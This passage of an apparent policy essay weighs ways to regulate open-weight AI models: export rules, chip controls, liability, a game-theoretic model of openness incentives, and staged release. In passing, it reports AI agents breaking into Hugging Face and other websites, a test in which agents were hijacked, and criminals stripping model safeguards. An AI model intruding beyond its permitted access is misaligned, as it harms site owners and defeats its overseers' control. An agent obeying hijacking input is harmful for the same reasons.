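China could have more success than other countries in restricting the Chinese model weights that worry them, because it has authority over the developers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on October 16 Beijing proposed controls on 40 technologies, many of them in AI, and immediately required companies to register any exports of them. Licensing a technology abroad triggers registration, but it isn't clear when releasing a model counts as an export. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is not stopping the flow of open models now but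 is making clear that it can. Other governments can't rely on China's controls, because Beijing would choose which models to hold back and why.

### Export controls on chips

Khawam recommends controlling chokepoints, and computing power is an obvious candidate. On November 19, 2026, an American rule removed the control on model weights and added new controls on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

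The rule is meant to stop a Chinese developer from renting chips in, say, Malaysia that it could not buy for use at home. It also places duties on data centres outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, so companies may challenge the change in court.

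The rule could slow the training of China's next models, including closed ones. It doesn't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 already in circulation, or prevent an American criminal from renting American chips to run one. The rule depends on where the customer is based and how much computing power the customer uses, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. This makes it easier to enforce than a test of a model's ability, but much less precise.

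### Liability and safe harbours

Holding developers liable for harm could encourage them to be careful without a regulator having to approve each model. Liability suits internal accidents especially well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the responsible company was known, had money and had kept records.

Liability rules are harder to apply to misuse of an open model. AI Frontiers objects that several American states have tried to make developers liable for what others do with their models, even though courts and lawmakers disagree about what reasonable care means. An open developer can't cite monitoring or account bans in its defence, so the same law puts it at a greater disadvantage than a closed one. A foreign startup with no local assets might ignore the law.

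The law could protect a developer from some legal claims if its model passed the required tests. This would give open developers a clear route to compliance, which AI Frontiers says they lack. However, if the tests missed a danger, the victims would bear more of the loss.

The Manhattan Institute uses the term "safe harbour" differently, for its proposal to relax competition law for laboratories that regularly publish open models which have passed an independent safety test. The institute hopes this would give companies an American alternative to Chinese models that they can rely on when making plans. It reports that 81% of larger Chinese open models have one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

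The institute admits that such models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to give away the laboratories' secrets. A laboratory that would rather not publish a model also benefits if the model fails its safety test, so it has little reason to make the model pass. The tests and the consequences of failing them would therefore have to be outside the laboratory's control.

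### How rewards for openness affect developers

A government can also encourage open release by exempting open models from some duties, as the EU does for smaller ones. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, use game theory to study how developers might respond. Their model has a developer and a specialist company that fine-tunes the developer's model, and events happen in this order:

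1. The regulator sets a threshold for openness, θ, between 0 and 1, and a cost, p, for any model below it.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share revenue. The developer's share is δ when the model is fully closed, and shrinks as the model becomes more open.
3. The developer chooses how open to make the model. This level, ω, runs from almost 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and exactly 0 means that the developer withholds the model.
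4. The specialist decides how far to improve the model, from its original performance α₀ to a new level α₁.

Revenue equals the final performance. The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where the developer pays p only if ω is below θ. The first term is its share of revenue plus the value of a good reputation for openness, which depends on ε. The next two are the cost of preparing an open release and the cost of running the model for customers, which depends on c.

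The specialist finds a more open model cheaper to improve but has to pay more to run it. Its best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

The developer can predict this response, so it compares what it would earn by staying closed with what it would earn by opening the model just enough to meet the threshold. The table applies the equations to a weak model (α₀ = 0.1) and a strong one (α₀ = 1), with θ = 0.2, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01.

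| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's payoff if closed, before paying p | 0.049 | 0.490 |
| Developer's payoff at the threshold | 0.046 | 0.237 |
| Value of p above which it opens the model | 0.003 | 0.253 |
| Specialist's payoff, closed | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Specialist's payoff at the threshold | 0.078 | 0.616 |

A small cost for staying closed is enough to make the weak model's developer open it, because the developer gives up little revenue and the specialist improves the model a lot. The strong model's developer already earns well without the specialist's help, so it would open the model only if the cost of staying closed took more than half of its payoff.

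A stricter threshold can make a developer poorer, or remove its model from the market, without making anything more open. At θ = 0.4, the strong model's developer would lose about 0.02 by complying. It would rather stay closed and pay any cost up to 0.49, and it would withhold the model if the cost were higher.

These calculations keep δ fixed, but Qiu and colleagues let the companies renegotiate it after the regulator sets the rule. This changes the results, and for weak models it can leave both companies better off than without regulation. They conclude that regulators should adjust their rules as models improve.

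The result is mildly reassuring about the EU's exemption, since a modest reward should mostly encourage the release of weaker models. But Qiu and colleagues leave harm to outsiders out of their calculations, so they can't determine how much openness is safe. They also include only one developer of general-purpose models, so they can't account for competition between developers. Moonshot and Z.ai, for example, may publish strong models partly to win users from closed rivals.

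### Harmful use and defence

A law against hacking applies whether the attacker used ChatGPT, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. Governments can also control the materials and services that an attacker needs. AI Frontiers cites fertiliser sellers, synthetic biology companies and banks that block suspicious payments. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks by companies that make DNA to order. These checks can stop someone from buying part of a dangerous virus, even if they used a private copy of a model to design the order.

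These rules place almost no burden on ordinary AI users, but they have gaps. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check its orders, and a hacker often needs only a computer. Punishment after the fact may not deter someone in a country that won't extradite them. Laws against hacking also usually require intent, so they fit poorly when a company's agents break into a website by accident.

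Funding better defence does not depend on who published which model. In the earlier example, defenders fix 20% of the remaining software flaws each month, so 41% remain when an open model catches up after four months. If more money raised the rate to 30%, only 24% would remain. Defenders would need about 6.4 months to reach 24% at the old rate, so the faster repairs would have the same effect as delaying the open model by ten weeks. The rates are invented, but the volunteers who had to repair PHP in October 2026 would clearly have benefited from more help.

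Funding for defences helps less when they take years to build, as Amodei expects in biology. Governments there would have to pay for measures such as vaccines and disease monitoring well before any particular model appeared.

### Does stricter scrutiny of open release work?

Özcan and colleagues say open weights have "no undo button", meaning that their release cannot be reversed. A regulator can therefore accept weaker evidence when approving a closed model than when approving an open one. This is the best argument for stricter scrutiny of open release, and it holds even if open models are no more dangerous on average.

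Delaying the release of a model's weights can be better than publishing them at once, even when immediate publication would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a serious danger that would cause 100 units of harm if the weights became public. If the model is harmless, publishing the weights brings 5 units of benefit a year for four years. Publishing at once is worth 8 units on average (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). The developer could instead offer the model as a service for a year and publish the weights only if no danger appears. If a year is enough to find out, this is worth 13.5 units on average (0.9 × 15).

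Critics usually reply that such rules bind only the developers who obey them, while everyone else downloads a foreign model. If a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model during that year, waiting achieves nothing. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a release exceeds 55%, because 13.5 − 0.55 × 100 × 0.1 = 8.

The reply is therefore convincing for a model that only matches what people can already download, but weak for one far ahead of every other open model. The length of the delay also matters. Open developers catch up with closed ones within months, so a foreign rival could easily match a model during a year's delay but is much less likely to in six weeks. Tse and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of testing to how close an open model is to the best closed ones. Comparing it with the best open models would be more useful here.

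Foreign developers do take some safety precautions. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks and helped write a framework under which developers should suspend some releases. But both steps were voluntary, and a rival could decide differently.

The concern about users switching to foreign models applies mostly to honest users. Just Security also published an argument that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models further. Wider use of Chinese models could make companies less secure. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 CAISI test in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than those built on leading American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models, so a company that switched from gpt-oss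 to DeepSeek might have taken on more risk. The difference would matter less to a criminal, who could remove the safeguards from either model.

It is unclear how many users a stricter rule would drive away. By April 2026, Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to the Manhattan Institute, which attributes their success mainly to price. Those users moved before the United States had restricted any open model. Restrictions on closed models can also drive users away. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in the same month that the Commerce Department's order cut off Fable 5, and customers who needed a replacement could download GLM-5.2 for free.

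The reply is much weaker against rules on internal use. If OpenAI had to get an outside review before giving an experimental model internet access, no customer would lose a product or have a reason to switch to a Chinese one. The review might slow OpenAI down compared with its foreign rivals, but the regulator would know which company to inspect and where to find it.
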